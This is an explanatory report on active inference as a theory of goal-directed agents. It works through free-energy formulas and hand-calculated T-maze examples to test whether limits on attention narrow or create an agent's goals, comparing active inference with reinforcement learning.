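# Active inference and goal-directed AI agents: how limits on attention shape behaviour

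## What active inference is, and what "attention" means in it

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that came from neuroscience, chiefly from the work of Karl Friston at University College London. According to the theory, an agent uses a probabilistic model of its surroundings to predict what it will sense. When its sensations differ from the prediction, the agent can revise its beliefs, or it can act so that its next sensation fits the prediction better. A goal is a prediction that the agent keeps fixed while it changes the world to match. Neuroscientists use active inference to model brains, and some engineers use it to design robots and software agents, as an alternative to the much more established methods of reinforcement learning.

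Every such agent works under limits. Eyes point in one direction at a time, memory holds a few items, and planning takes time that the situation may not allow. These limits suggest two separate ideas. One is that a shortage of attention makes an agent single-minded, which would explain why someone who talks while driving falls silent at a difficult junction. The other is that limits give agents their goals in the first place, and that active inference explains how. Testing these ideas requires care with the word "attention", which has at least four meanings in this literature, only one of which is a limit by definition.

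### Beliefs, observations and free energy

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. A hidden state is a fact about the world that the agent has to infer from its observations. For example, if a person at a desk wonders whether the tea beside them is still hot, the tea's temperature is the hidden state and the sight of steam is an observation. Steam is an imperfect guide to the temperature, since hot tea may show no steam against a bright window.

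The generative model is the agent's probabilistic account of how hidden states produce observations and, in models that include time, how those states change with the agent's actions. Suppose, for illustration, that the tea drinker's model gives hot tea a probability of 0.9, and gives steam a probability of 0.8 if the tea is hot and 0.1 if it is cold. The person looks and sees no steam. The model gives "hot, no steam" a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "cold, no steam" a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The total probability of no steam is therefore 0.27, so by Bayes' rule the person should now believe the tea is hot with probability 0.18/0.27, or two thirds.

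With two hidden states this takes a moment. With many it becomes impossible, because the total runs over every combination. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, gives the example of a model with 80 parameters that can each take ten values: the sum then has 10⁸⁰ terms. Active inference therefore turns the problem into one of gradual improvement. The agent holds a candidate belief q(s) about the hidden state s, and adjusts it to lower a quantity with the name variational free energy:

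F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation and p(s|o) is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the model gave it a low probability. Since the divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprise.

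This form of F contains quantities that the agent cannot compute, but F also equals the average, under q, of ln q(s) − ln p(o,s), which the agent can compute. The joint probability p(o,s) is the model's prior probability for the state times the probability of the observation given that state, and the agent has both. Parr and Friston (2017), in *Working memory, attention, and salience in active inference*, derive the bound starting from the surprise. They write the surprise as minus the logarithm of an average and then move the logarithm inside the average, which by Jensen's inequality can only make the expression larger or leave it unchanged.

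For the tea, the surprise of seeing no steam is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If the person still believes "hot" at 0.9, the divergence from the correct belief is 0.15, so F is 1.46. Moving the belief to two thirds brings the divergence to zero and F down to 1.31. The surprise does not depend on q, so changing q can lower F only by bringing the belief closer to the correct one. De Vries points out that an unrestricted search ends at exactly the belief given by Bayes' rule. In practice, designers restrict the search to a convenient family of beliefs, such as bell curves, and some divergence remains.

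At 1.31, the person can't improve any further by thinking, but they can still boil the kettle. If they pour fresh tea and now see steam, that observation has a probability of 0.73 under the same model, so its surprise is only 0.31. Action can lower surprise by changing the observation that goes into the model's formula, though it can't change the formula itself.

In perception, the figure of 0.9 was an ordinary expectation that the person revised in light of evidence, but in action it was a goal that the person acted to bring about. If it were only an expectation, then after a week of cold tea the person would come to expect cold tea and stop being surprised. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, told Filan that the usual remedy is for some predictions not to update. For example, evolution has fixed the prediction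 of a normal body temperature, so a person who gets cold puts on a sweater instead of just learning to expect the cold. Without fixed predictions, on Kulveit's account, the agent would explore a little and then make its environment more predictable, with no drive toward anything useful. Engineers building agents usually write the goal down separately, as a probability distribution called the prior preference, which gives preferred outcomes high probability.

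Filan was not fully persuaded that perception and action are the same process, and asked why someone who predicts a cup in their field of view should not just look at a picture of a cup. Part of the answer depends on what the preference is about. Parr and Friston attach preferences to observations, so a film of steam can satisfy an agent that prefers to see steam. De Vries attaches them to hidden states. An agent that prefers hot tea, and whose model includes the fact that films are not hot, is harder to satisfy with a substitute. The designer chooses between these approaches, since the definition of F does not require either.

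An action affects only observations the agent has not yet made, so to plan, the agent needs a forward-looking score, called the expected free energy. The next section includes a hand calculation of this score for a maze.

It would be convenient if F already contained a charge for limited thinking. There is some appearance that it does. Another way of writing it is

F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − (the average of ln p(o|s) under q)

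in which the KL term, the complexity, measures how far the agent has moved from its prior belief, and the subtracted term, the accuracy, measures how well the new belief accounts for the observation. De Vries goes further, and reads the divergence in the earlier formula as the cost of solving the inference problem, so that a cruder model with efficient inference can score better than a finer one with poor inference. That is right as far as errors go. But the divergence counts how wrong the resulting belief is, and an agent could spend an hour getting it to zero without F registering the hour. A limit on time, memory or sensing has to come in separately, through a restriction on q or on the sensors or through an explicit price. (There is a second quantity with the name free energy that does put a price on information used in choosing. It comes up later, with agents that pay for information.)

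### A principle about living things and a recipe for agents

The free-energy principle is a claim about every system that keeps itself in existence. It differs in kind from active inference, although the two terms are often used interchangeably. Parr and Friston motivate the principle with the example of a flightless animal at a cliff edge, which stays intact only if it stays on one side. More generally, an organism has to keep to a small set of the conditions it could be in. Over the long run, keeping to a small set of likely conditions is the same as keeping average surprise low.

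The formal version, as de Vries sets it out, needs three assumptions. The states of the system and its environment change according to a fixed law, with random fluctuations. Their long-run probability distribution is stable, even though the system keeps consuming energy. Finally, the inside of the system and the outside influence each other only through a layer of sensory and active states, called the Markov blanket. Given these assumptions, the internal and active states tend to move toward conditions of lower surprise. To describe the system as an agent with beliefs, one must also interpret its internal states as encoding a probability distribution over the outside world. De Vries acknowledges that this step is "not forced by the dynamics themselves". Friston said in a 2018 interview that the principle cannot be falsified, any more than Hamilton's principle of stationary action in mechanics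 can. One can only ask whether a given system conforms to it.

For practical purposes, active inference is a procedure for building agents. The designer lists the hidden states and observations, writes a generative model and a prior preference, has the agent update its beliefs by lowering F, and has it choose among plans by expected free energy. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) presents active inference as a refinement of the free-energy principle, which it classes as a descriptive framework. The principle is too general to settle questions about focus, because it fits both distractible and single-minded animals, which all persist. Finding out whether a limit narrows behaviour requires looking at specific agents with specific models and limits.

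Friston introduced the principle in papers of 2005 and 2009, and by 2010 he was proposing it as a possible unified theory of the brain. Much of the early work modelled continuous signals and treated action as something like a reflex that cancels prediction errors. Later models, including the one in Parr and Friston's paper, use discrete states and compare whole sequences of actions, which brings them much closer to the planning problems of AI. In 2022 Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston published the textbook *Active Inference*, which approaches the subject by a "low road" that starts from Bayesian inference and a "high road" that starts from the requirements of staying alive.

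Active inference is still unfinished as a theory. Kulveit compared its mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when it was unclear which formulations were equivalent. He also thought that neuroscientists now largely accept its account of perception, in which brains predict their inputs, but that its account of action remains more controversial. The engineering case is even less developed. De Vries argues from first principles that active inference suits robots with little time and power, but offers no benchmark comparison with existing methods.

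In reinforcement learning, the main rival to active inference, an agent receives a number called a reward after it acts, and it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. It learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. (In active inference, "policy" means a sequence of future actions.) Many methods also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward to come from a given state. If a hot sip of tea gives a reward of one, then a boiling kettle has value because it leads to hot sips, even though it gives no reward itself. Gathering information has no separate reward, so designers often add a bonus for exploration. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* presents it as an advantage that active inference needs no such bonus. De Vries makes the related point that active inference scores beliefs about states, whereas standard reinforcement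 learning scores the states themselves. But a reinforcement learner can also plan over its beliefs, which makes the contrast much less sharp.

### Four meanings of attention

Parr and Friston begin by complaining that psychologists use "attention" for two very different phenomena, weighting signals and choosing where to look. Engineers also use it for a limit on information and for an operation inside neural networks.

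The agent weights each signal by its precision, which is how reliable the agent takes the signal to be (technically, the inverse of the variance). Suppose the tea drinker expects the tea to be at 60 degrees, but the signal from their fingers on the cup indicates 40. If the expectation and the signal are equally precise, the best estimate is 50. If the signal is three times as precise, the best estimate is 45. Attending to the fingers, in this sense, means raising the weight on their signal. According to the theory, this weight in the brain is the gain on neurons that carry prediction errors, which works much like a volume control.

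Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, tested the idea by simulating the Posner task, a standard experiment on spatial attention. A cue suggests where a target will appear, and people respond faster when the cue is right. In the simulations, the precision of sensory data depends on the state of the world, so a cue can change how much weight the model gives to different data. The simulated responses showed the familiar attentional bias, along with trade-offs between speed and accuracy. This shows that the mechanism can produce these effects, but not that brains use it. Brown and Friston (2013), in *The functional anatomy of attention*, looked for the mechanism in magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They fitted competing models to the recordings and found it almost certain that the responses were partly due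 to differences in the gain of superficial pyramidal cells, the neurons that the theory assigns to prediction errors. This is decent support for variable gain, but it doesn't show whether the total amount of gain is limited.

Treating precision as the whole of attention also faces a good objection. Ransom (2020) describes someone who walks past a yard where a dog is seldom present but sometimes startles passers-by. The walker watches the fence anyway. If attention goes to the signals expected to carry the most reliable information, the fence is a poor place to look, and the obvious explanation is that the walker does not like being startled. A defender of active inference can answer that preferences help determine where the walker looks, since expected free energy includes them. That may well be correct, but it explains the case by a different mechanism from precision weighting. It also means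 that a goal is directing attention here, rather than attention producing a goal.

Parr and Friston use the word "salience" for the question of where to look, which is a question about actions. A location is salient if looking there would do the most to reduce the agent's uncertainty. Their simulated agent views scenes divided into four quadrants, two of which each contain a picture of a cat, a bird or some seeds, and it sees only the quadrant its eye points at. After two scenes, a cue indicates, usually with 90 per cent reliability, which of them a later test is likely to concern. After a delay, the agent has to judge whether a test scene matches either of the originals. A glance is useful if the agent cannot already predict its result, so the agent has to keep track of what it has seen. In *Attention or salience?* (2019), Parr and Friston again distinguish gain, which depends on estimating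 how precise the data are, from salience, which comes from the need to sample them.

The two can work together. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* considers someone looking for a red pen on a desk. If the person's model treats redness and the shape of a pen as especially informative, the person can expect to learn most by looking at red, pen-shaped things. Here precision guides the search in advance, whereas gain would only change the weight of data already coming in. *Reclaiming saliency* proposes that the brain coordinates the two in a rhythm, with eye movements occurring when precision is low.

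Salience presupposes a limit on what the agent can see. If Parr and Friston's agent could see all four quadrants at once, it would have no reason to prefer one glance to another. But the designers built that limit into the eye, and the salience calculation only determines how the agent uses its limited view.

A hard cap on information is a true limit, usually measured by mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose one of eight cups is hot, and each is equally likely to be. Finding it takes three bits. An agent whose sensors pass on at most one bit per look can learn only which group of four contains the hot cup before it has to look again. The cap could also apply to what the agent remembers, or to how much of what it knows can influence its choice of action, and the consequences differ. In the last case, for example, the agent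 may see everything and still be unable to act on most of it.

In a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, attention is a step in the computation. For each position in a text, the network scores the positions it can draw on, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions. This operation is not a bottleneck by itself, though people probably treat it as one because weights that add up to one look like a budget. The average is a long list of numbers that can hold information about many words at once, the network usually computes many such averages in parallel, and each new position gets fresh weights over the text available to it. If a language model works under a tight limit, the limit comes from something else, such as the maximum length of text it can take in.

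Precision weighting by itself doesn't involve a shortage either. An agent that estimates precision correctly weights each signal by its reliability, so two reliable signals both get a high weight. Feldman and Friston list "competition for attentional resources" among the effects that their simulations reproduce, but competition can arise without a fixed total amount of precision, because the probabilities of rival explanations for the same input must add up to one in any Bayesian model.

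A bottleneck appears once the total is limited. Suppose the agent has two cups to monitor, starts with a precision of 1 about the temperature of each, and has 4 units of sensory precision to spend. If it splits them evenly, it ends with a precision of 3 on each cup, which is a variance of 1/3 on each. If it spends everything on one cup, the variance there falls to 1/5 and stays at 1 on the other. Knowing more about one cup now means knowing less about the other. (The budget has to concern how good the signals really are, as when an eye turns its sharp central region toward something. Trusting a blurry signal more does not make it any less blurry.)

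Even then, an agent that cares equally about both cups does best to split its attention evenly, because the even split leaves a total variance of 0.67 and the lopsided one leaves 1.2. An agent should favour one cup only to the extent that the cup matters more to it or the cup's signal is more useful for some other reason.

### Three claims about limits and goals

The most modest claim about limits is that they select among goals an agent already has. The driver at the junction wanted to arrive safely and to keep talking, and the shortage of attention determined which goal the driver acted on for the next few seconds. Researchers can test this claim in an artificial agent by tightening the limit while keeping the preferences or rewards fixed, then checking whether the agent pursues fewer goals.

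The claim that limits create goals is much stronger. To support it, an agent would have to pursue something absent from the preferences or rewards its designer gave it, and stop pursuing it when the limit is lifted. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a forgetful person may start leaving their keys in the same bowl every evening. Poor memory explains the new habit, but the habit serves an existing wish to find the keys in the morning. Whether it counts as a new goal or only a new means is partly a matter of definition, so it is essential to know what the agent wanted at the start.

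A further claim is that active inference explains these effects better than its rivals do. Showing that an active inference agent becomes focused under a limit is not enough to establish this, because a reinforcement learner might do the same. The reinforcement learner has to face the same limit with the same information and an equivalent goal, and either behave differently or need extra mechanisms to behave the same way. If it narrows its behaviour just as readily, the limit itself is the more natural explanation.

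## A two-armed maze worked by hand: how preferences and curiosity choose an action

Working through a simple agent by hand makes it easier to see whether a limit can change what an agent does while its goal stays the same. The usual example in this literature is a rat in a T-maze. The rat starts at a junction between two arms. One arm holds a reward, but the rat does not know which. A cue elsewhere in the maze indicates the correct arm. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021), the rat must stay in whichever arm it enters, so it cannot correct a wrong guess. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) uses a harder version that allows moves only between adjacent places, so the rat has to plan further ahead to use the cue.

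The rat can gamble on an arm or go and look at the cue. To compare the two, it needs a score that puts reward and information on the same scale.

### The score for a plan

That score is the expected free energy, G, which averages over the observations that a plan might bring. A lower G is better. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, sets out its two usual forms. The first is

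G = KL[q(o|π) || p\*(o)] + (the average of H[p(o|s)] under q)

Here π is the policy (the agent's plan), q(o|π) is the agent's forecast of its observations under that policy, and p\*(o) is the prior preference. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. It is zero when the outcome is certain and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, for a fair coin.

The first term, risk, measures how far the forecast is from what the agent prefers. The second, ambiguity, measures how unpredictable the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. For example, a chair in poor light can look like a chair at one glance and a dog at the next, and turning on the light lowers this ambiguity.

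The second form has the sign reversed, so higher is better:

−G = (the average of ln p\*(o) under q) + (H[q(o|π)] − the average of H[p(o|s)] under q)

The first bracket is the expected log preference, which serves as the reward. The second is the information gain, which is the agent's total uncertainty about the next observation minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the hidden state. This difference is the mutual information between state and observation, and it equals the average amount by which the observation will change the agent's beliefs about the state. The two forms of G agree because the risk is the negative entropy of the forecast minus the expected log preference, and adding the ambiguity to it gives G.

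Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, divide the information gain into salience, which concerns hidden states, and novelty, which concerns the parameters of the agent's own model. They also show that if the designer attaches preferences to hidden states instead of observations, the risk stays the same or grows, because it then includes an extra term for any gap between the beliefs that the observations would produce and the beliefs that the preferences imply.

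The agent turns scores into choices with a rule called the softmax:

probability of π = e^(−G(π)) / (the sum of e^(−G) over all the plans)

A plan whose G is one nat lower is therefore about 2.7 times as probable. The full rule also has a term for how well each plan accounts for past observations, but it doesn't affect a first move. In many simulations, including Kouw's and those in *Sophisticated Inference*, the agent simply takes the most probable action.

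This score gives equal weight to a nat of information and a nat of preference. Kouw derives this equal weighting as a special case. He requires the agent's plans to have a minimum expected information gain, and this constraint produces a weight on the information gain. A weight of 1 gives expected free energy, while a weight of 0 gives an agent with no curiosity. Researchers disagree about whether the information term follows from the free-energy principle or is an addition to it, and this question matters more when a reinforcement learner is placed in the maze.

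### Guess or look

The following example and its calculations are this report's own. The correct arm is equally likely to be the left or the right. It gives a reward with probability 0.9 and a loss with probability 0.1, and the wrong arm reverses these probabilities. The cue shows the correct side with probability κ. The rat chooses between the left arm, the right arm and the cue, and it evaluates only its next move.

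The agent's log preferences are 2 for a reward, −2 for a loss and 0 for either signal from the cue, each minus a constant of 2.254 that makes the probabilities add up to one. The resulting probabilities are 0.776 for a reward, 0.014 for a loss and 0.105 for each signal.

If we leave out the constant, each arm has an expected log preference of zero because a reward and a loss are equally likely. The cue's is also zero. The rat's preferences therefore don't favour any first move, so its choice depends on how much information it expects each move to provide.

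The uncertainty about an arm's outcome is 0.693 nats before the rat enters it and would be 0.325 nats if the rat knew the true side, so entering an arm yields 0.368 nats of information. A perfect cue yields 0.693 nats, while a cue with κ = 0.75 yields 0.131.

| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either arm | 1.561 | 0.325 | 1.886 | 0.368 |
| Cue, κ = 1 | 1.561 | 0 | 1.561 | 0.693 |
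| Cue, κ = 0.9 | 1.561 | 0.325 | 1.886 | 0.368 |
| Cue, κ = 0.75 | 1.561 | 0.562 | 2.123 | 0.131 |

At κ = 0.9, the cue and the arms tie because they are equally reliable guides to which side the reward is on. The rat checks the cue when κ is higher and enters an arm when it is lower, though the left and right arms still tie with each other. So a poorer channel changes what the rat does even though its goal is the same.

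The switch is sharp because the rat always takes the best move. If it sampled its move from the softmax probabilities instead, it would go to a perfect cue 41 per cent of the time and to a cue with κ = 0.75 about 28 per cent of the time, with a gradual change in between.

The rat with the poor cue heads straight for an arm because it will learn more about which side the reward is on from the outcome there than from the cue. Someone who recorded only its movements could easily misread this as focus, but the rat isn't any keener on the reward. Multiplying its preferences for reward and loss by ten would not change any of these choices.

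The rat's choice depends on the κ in its generative model, so a rat that wrongly believes a blurry cue is sharp will still go and look.

### Planning over future beliefs

The rat above wants the information for its own sake, without considering that knowing the side would help it choose an arm afterwards. Friston and colleagues call an agent that does consider this "sophisticated", a term they take from economics. For each action, such an agent forecasts the possible observations, works out what it would believe after each one, and scores its next action from those beliefs. It then averages those scores to evaluate the current action. The tree of possibilities grows very quickly, so in their simulations the agent abandons any branch whose probability falls below 1/16.

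Suppose the rat plans two moves and must stay in any arm it enters for a second outcome. If κ = 0.75 and the rat looks first, it can pick the indicated arm and win with probability 0.7, which is worth 0.8 in expected log preference. Adding the information from both moves brings the total to 1.22 (again leaving out the constant), compared with 0.51 for guessing and staying. This rat would check any cue with κ above about 0.55. The earlier threshold of 0.9 therefore came from two limits together, a poor cue and a short plan.

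Friston and colleagues ran a similar comparison over 32 trials of two moves each. The cue was right 95 per cent of the time, and after the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left. The rat that planned two moves checked the cue until trial 16, when it was confident enough to go straight to the left arm. The rat that planned one move was less confident early on, but it stopped checking sooner, at trial 10. On this version of the task, planning only one move gave a slight advantage.

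When the cue was then made mildly unpleasant, the two-move rat continued to use it and switched at trial 12. The one-move rat stayed at the starting point throughout, so it avoided every shock but got no rewards. The hand-worked rat cannot stay put. In a larger maze with barriers of unpleasant squares, even a rat that knew the barriers' locations got stuck behind one unless it planned at least four moves ahead, because the way round first led away from the goal. In both cases, the rat got stuck because it planned too few moves ahead, which is hard to describe as focus.

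Kouw's T-maze has a perfect cue and arms that match the true side 98 per cent of the time. The expected-free-energy agent, planning three moves ahead, visited the cue and then reached the rewarding arm in all 200 trials. Q-MDP, a comparison agent that chooses as if all uncertainty will vanish after its next move, guessed the wrong arm in 18 per cent of trials. It is a weak comparison because it is built to place no value on information. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) objects that an ordinary expected-utility agent also prefers the cue if it compares whole plans.

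### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

The designers of all these rats wrote the preferences by hand. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) tests how much the form of the preferences matters. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one state, while a soft preference spreads it over several, in this paper according to distance from the goal. Either kind can also be shaped, meaning that it changes from step to step to give the agent a series of intermediate goals.

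The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right. They could see where they were, but they had to learn what their actions did. Each agent considered 256 sequences of four actions, of which only six led to the goal. Ten agents of each kind had 200 attempts.

With hard, shaped preferences, all ten agents reached the goal in every attempt from the eighth onward. Agents with soft, shaped preferences also did well but failed occasionally throughout. Without shaping, both kinds learned more slowly, and their success rate dropped sharply at around the fiftieth attempt before recovering to at least 60 per cent in most later attempts. Among these unshaped agents, those with soft preferences were at the goal 15 per cent of the time and those with hard preferences 14.2 per cent, a difference too small to mean much with ten agents in each group.

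The agents with hard, shaped preferences settled on one route and learned little about the rest of the grid, while the agents without shaping eventually found all six routes. The shaped agents were focused even though they had no shortage of attention, so one has to check how an agent's preferences were written before attributing its focus to a limit on attention.

The failures without shaping occurred because a plan could have a lower risk when the agent knew less about where it led. Suppose a preference assigns a probability of 0.92 to the goal tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. A plan that certainly ends on a wrong tile has a risk of 4.6 nats, while a plan the agent knows nothing about, so that every tile seems equally likely, has a risk of only 1.9. Torresan and colleagues found that unfamiliar plans that could not succeed sometimes became more probable than plans that could. The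 agents often reached the goal anyway, because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with the same action and took the action with the highest total. The flaw also helped by encouraging the agents to try plans they had neglected.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that writing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function, and that minimising free energy does not produce goals by itself. This counts against the claim that limits create goals, at least for agents of this kind. These agents are given their goals, and a limit affects only how they pursue them.

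Animals have no designer to set their goals, so in active inference the goals usually come from predictions that do not update, called "fixed priors". Kulveit, who told Filan that he finds the term unfortunate, offered a guess about how the mechanism arose. Animals had circuits that regulated the body before they had large brains. Evolution could attach a general-purpose predictor to those circuits and fix only a few important quantities, since DNA has no room to specify something like a career. The predictor learns the rest. For example, a person who has learned that they wear a jacket in cold weather expects to be wearing one, so they pick it up on the way out. In Kulveit's view, the learned belief "basically becomes something like a goal".

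This may be the best case for active inference as a source of new goals. But the jacket, much like the forgetful person's keys in the bowl, serves an older goal, in this case staying warm. It also comes from learning, and nothing in the story requires a shortage of attention.

### The dark room

If agents try to avoid surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this recurring objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. The usual reply, set out in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, is that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal whose model gives a high probability to being fed will find an empty room more and more surprising as it gets hungry. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be content in the dark. A review of the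 textbook, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, gives the same reply to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had recently restated the objection.

The reply is correct, but if one can always explain an agent's behaviour by giving it a suitable model, the theory doesn't predict whether the agent will stay in the room. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several problems: whether such a general theory has any empirical content, whether one can specify the conditions an organism seeks, and whether the theory accounts for exploration. The first two are manageable for an artificial agent because the designer writes down its preferences before it acts.

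*Sophisticated Inference* provides some direct evidence on exploration. Friston and colleagues put a rat in an eight-by-eight maze where it had no preferred location and did not know which squares would give it a mild shock. When its score included information gain, the rat visited nearly every square in 64 moves. When they removed information gain, it returned to its starting square after one move and stayed there for the rest of the run.

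So curiosity can get an agent out of the dark room, but it doesn't always. The rat that looked only one move ahead and found the cue unpleasant stayed where it was, even though its score included information gain. Whether an agent leaves depends on the sizes of the terms in its score and on how far ahead it looks.

Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, propose a different reason to leave the room. They suggest that an agent in the room expects conditions to become more volatile, so it gradually becomes less confident in its beliefs, until the room itself seems uncertain. But an agent that expects the room to stay the same would still have no reason to leave.

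### Wishful thinking

Even if a goal is a kind of belief, the T-maze rat can't satisfy it by coming to believe that it has already succeeded, because its preferences appear in G, which it uses to choose plans, but not in F, which it uses to update beliefs. If a cue with κ = 0.75 points left, the rat believes "left" with probability 0.75, however large the reward. Preferences and beliefs are less separate in agents that have to infer their own past actions, such as those of Torresan and colleagues. These agents consider a plan more probable if it would lead to something they prefer, so their preferences can influence what they believe they have done.

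Brains may not separate expectations from goals so neatly. Kulveit told Filan that active inference predicts some wishful thinking by default, since the same machinery handles both. For example, someone who hopes to see a friend may mistake a stranger's face for the friend's. Kulveit thinks this could explain many of the biases psychologists have catalogued.

Fisher and Hohwy agree that all thinking is wishful in this theory, but argue that it is "bridled by reality". A person who predicts coffee in their hand when there is none in the house will keep getting prediction errors. They also borrow an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if an agent kept succeeding with an entirely false model. They still expect biases to persist where the world rarely contradicts them, especially since agents tend to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs.

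That seems a reasonable defence, though it makes the theory hard to test on this point. By "wishful" they mean any belief that guides what the agent samples, including a gloomy one, so neither optimism nor pessimism would count against the general claim. Kulveit's version is easier to test because it makes a more specific prediction, that beliefs will lean toward what the person wants.

How quickly evidence corrects a hopeful belief also depends on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose a rat did let its hopes affect its beliefs, and started out 90 per cent sure that the reward was on the left. If a cue with κ = 0.75 pointed right, the rat would still be 75 per cent sure of the left, whereas an unbiased rat would be only 25 per cent sure. The hopeful rat would need three such signals to reach 25 per cent. A perfect cue would make either rat certain after one signal.

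## The same maze for a reinforcement learner: what differs and what does not

We can test what active inference adds by putting reinforcement learners in the hand-worked maze, with the same noisy arms and a cue that is right with probability κ. The learner receives c for a reward, −c for a loss and 0 for the cue. With c = 2, these values equal the rat's log preferences, apart from the constant. The result depends heavily on which learner we choose, because reinforcement learning ranges from simple trial and error to planning over beliefs.

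### Three learners in the maze

The simplest learner has no model of the maze. For each observation, it estimates the total reward that follows each action, and it improves these estimates over many trials. The correct side varies at random from trial to trial. If a trial lasts one move, both arms and the cue give an average reward of zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer any of them.

With two moves per trial, this learner can discover the cue. It learns that going left earns a high reward when the cue shows left, and the value of that situation then passes back to the move that led to it. It ends up looking before it chooses, although it has no curiosity and no notion of a hidden side. But this works only if the cue is still in view when it picks an arm. If it has to walk back to the junction first and remembers nothing, it picks an arm at random and the trip to the cue is wasted.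 The limit on memory changes the agent's behaviour even though its reward function stays the same.

A curious learner gets a bonus on top of its reward. Suppose the bonus is the information gain about the correct side, with a weight of one, and the learner looks one move ahead. It needs beliefs about the side to compute this bonus. Its score then equals −G plus a constant, so it behaves like the one-move active inference rat and visits the cue only if κ is above 0.9. Some designers reward surprise instead. In this maze, every first move has two equally likely results, so the average surprise is always 0.693 nats. A learner with that bonus has no more reason to look at a perfect cue than at one with κ = 0.5, which is a coin flip.

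A belief-state planner computes the belief it would hold after each possible observation and the action it would then take. Let b be its probability that the correct side is the left. The average reward is 0.8c in the correct arm and −0.8c in the wrong arm, so going left has an expected reward of 0.8c(2b − 1). At the start b is 0.5, so this is zero. If the cue shows left, b becomes κ and the expected reward of going left is 0.8c(2κ − 1). The right arm has the same expected reward if the cue shows right. Looking at the cue first is therefore worth 0.8c(2κ − 1), which is positive for any κ above 0.5.

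This planner has no separate term for information. With c = 2 and κ = 0.6, looking is worth 0.32, entirely because the planner chooses better afterwards. If the trip to the cue carried a penalty of 0.4, the planner would make it only when κ was above 0.625.

| Agent | Visits the cue when |
|---|---|
| Value learner, one move | No preference |
| Value learner, two moves, signal still in view | κ > 0.5 |
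| Learner with an information bonus, one move | κ > 0.9 |
| Belief-state planner, two moves | κ > 0.5 |
| Active inference, one move | κ > 0.9 |
| Active inference, two moves | κ > about 0.55 |

So the belief-state planner looks more often than the one-move active inference rat, which ignores every cue between 0.5 and 0.9. Most of that gap comes from the length of the plan, since the two-move rat ignores only cues below about 0.55. The rest comes from curiosity, which here discourages looking. A rat that enters an arm and stays there sees two outcomes and learns more from them about the correct side than it would from a very poor cue. Its score counts this knowledge even though the rat can no longer use it.

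The size of the payoffs changes the threshold for only one of these two planners. The belief-state planner has a threshold of 0.5 for any positive c. For the two-move active inference rat, making the preferences ten times stronger lowers the threshold to about 0.505, and making them ten times weaker raises it to about 0.77. Active inference has no exploration bonus to tune, but the designer still has to choose the scale of the preferences, which also controls how readily the agent explores.

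*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* makes a similar comparison and reaches a conclusion more favourable to active inference. In its maze, one arm pays 1,000 dollars per move and the other costs 1,000, the cue is perfect, and the agent can change arms after its first move. The active inference agent visits the cue and is then certain to collect 1,000 dollars. The reward maximiser chooses its first move at random only because it scores that move alone. If it planned both moves, it would find that visiting the cue leads to 1,000 dollars, that trying an arm leads to 2,000 or nothing with equal probability, an average of 1,000, and that staying put leaves it guessing on the second move. It would therefore always leave the middle, but would be indifferent between the cue and an arm.

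The paper attributes the preference for the cue to an aversion to risk, which it says expected free energy has and expected reward lacks, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. If the log preferences are 1,000 and −1,000, the gain and the loss cancel in the average, and the risk of the first move is the same at the cue as in an arm, just as both had a risk of 1.561 in the hand-worked maze with a perfect cue. The designer has to make losses weigh more than gains to produce an aversion to risk, and a reward function can do that too. The paper acknowledges that a loss of 1,001 dollars and a charge of one dollar for staying in the middle would make the reward maximiser act like the active inference agent. It objects that such numbers are arbitrary and hard to choose in a complex environment. That objection is fair, but the grid experiments of Torresan and colleagues showed that preference distributions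 need the same kind of care.

### Reading a preference as a reward

The case for treating the two approaches as equivalent starts by translating rewards into preferences. For any reward R, we can define a preference distribution in which the probability of a state is proportional to e^(βR), where β measures how strongly the agent cares about reward. The logarithm of that preference is βR minus a constant. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use this translation to prove when an active inference agent also maximises reward. They assume that the agent already knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding.

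As β grows without limit, the preference puts all its probability on the best states. The plan with the lowest expected free energy then also maximises expected reward. If several plans tie on expected reward, active inference picks the one whose future states are most varied, which keeps the agent's options open. For example, the two-move rat's threshold approaches the reward maximiser's 0.5 as its preferences get stronger.

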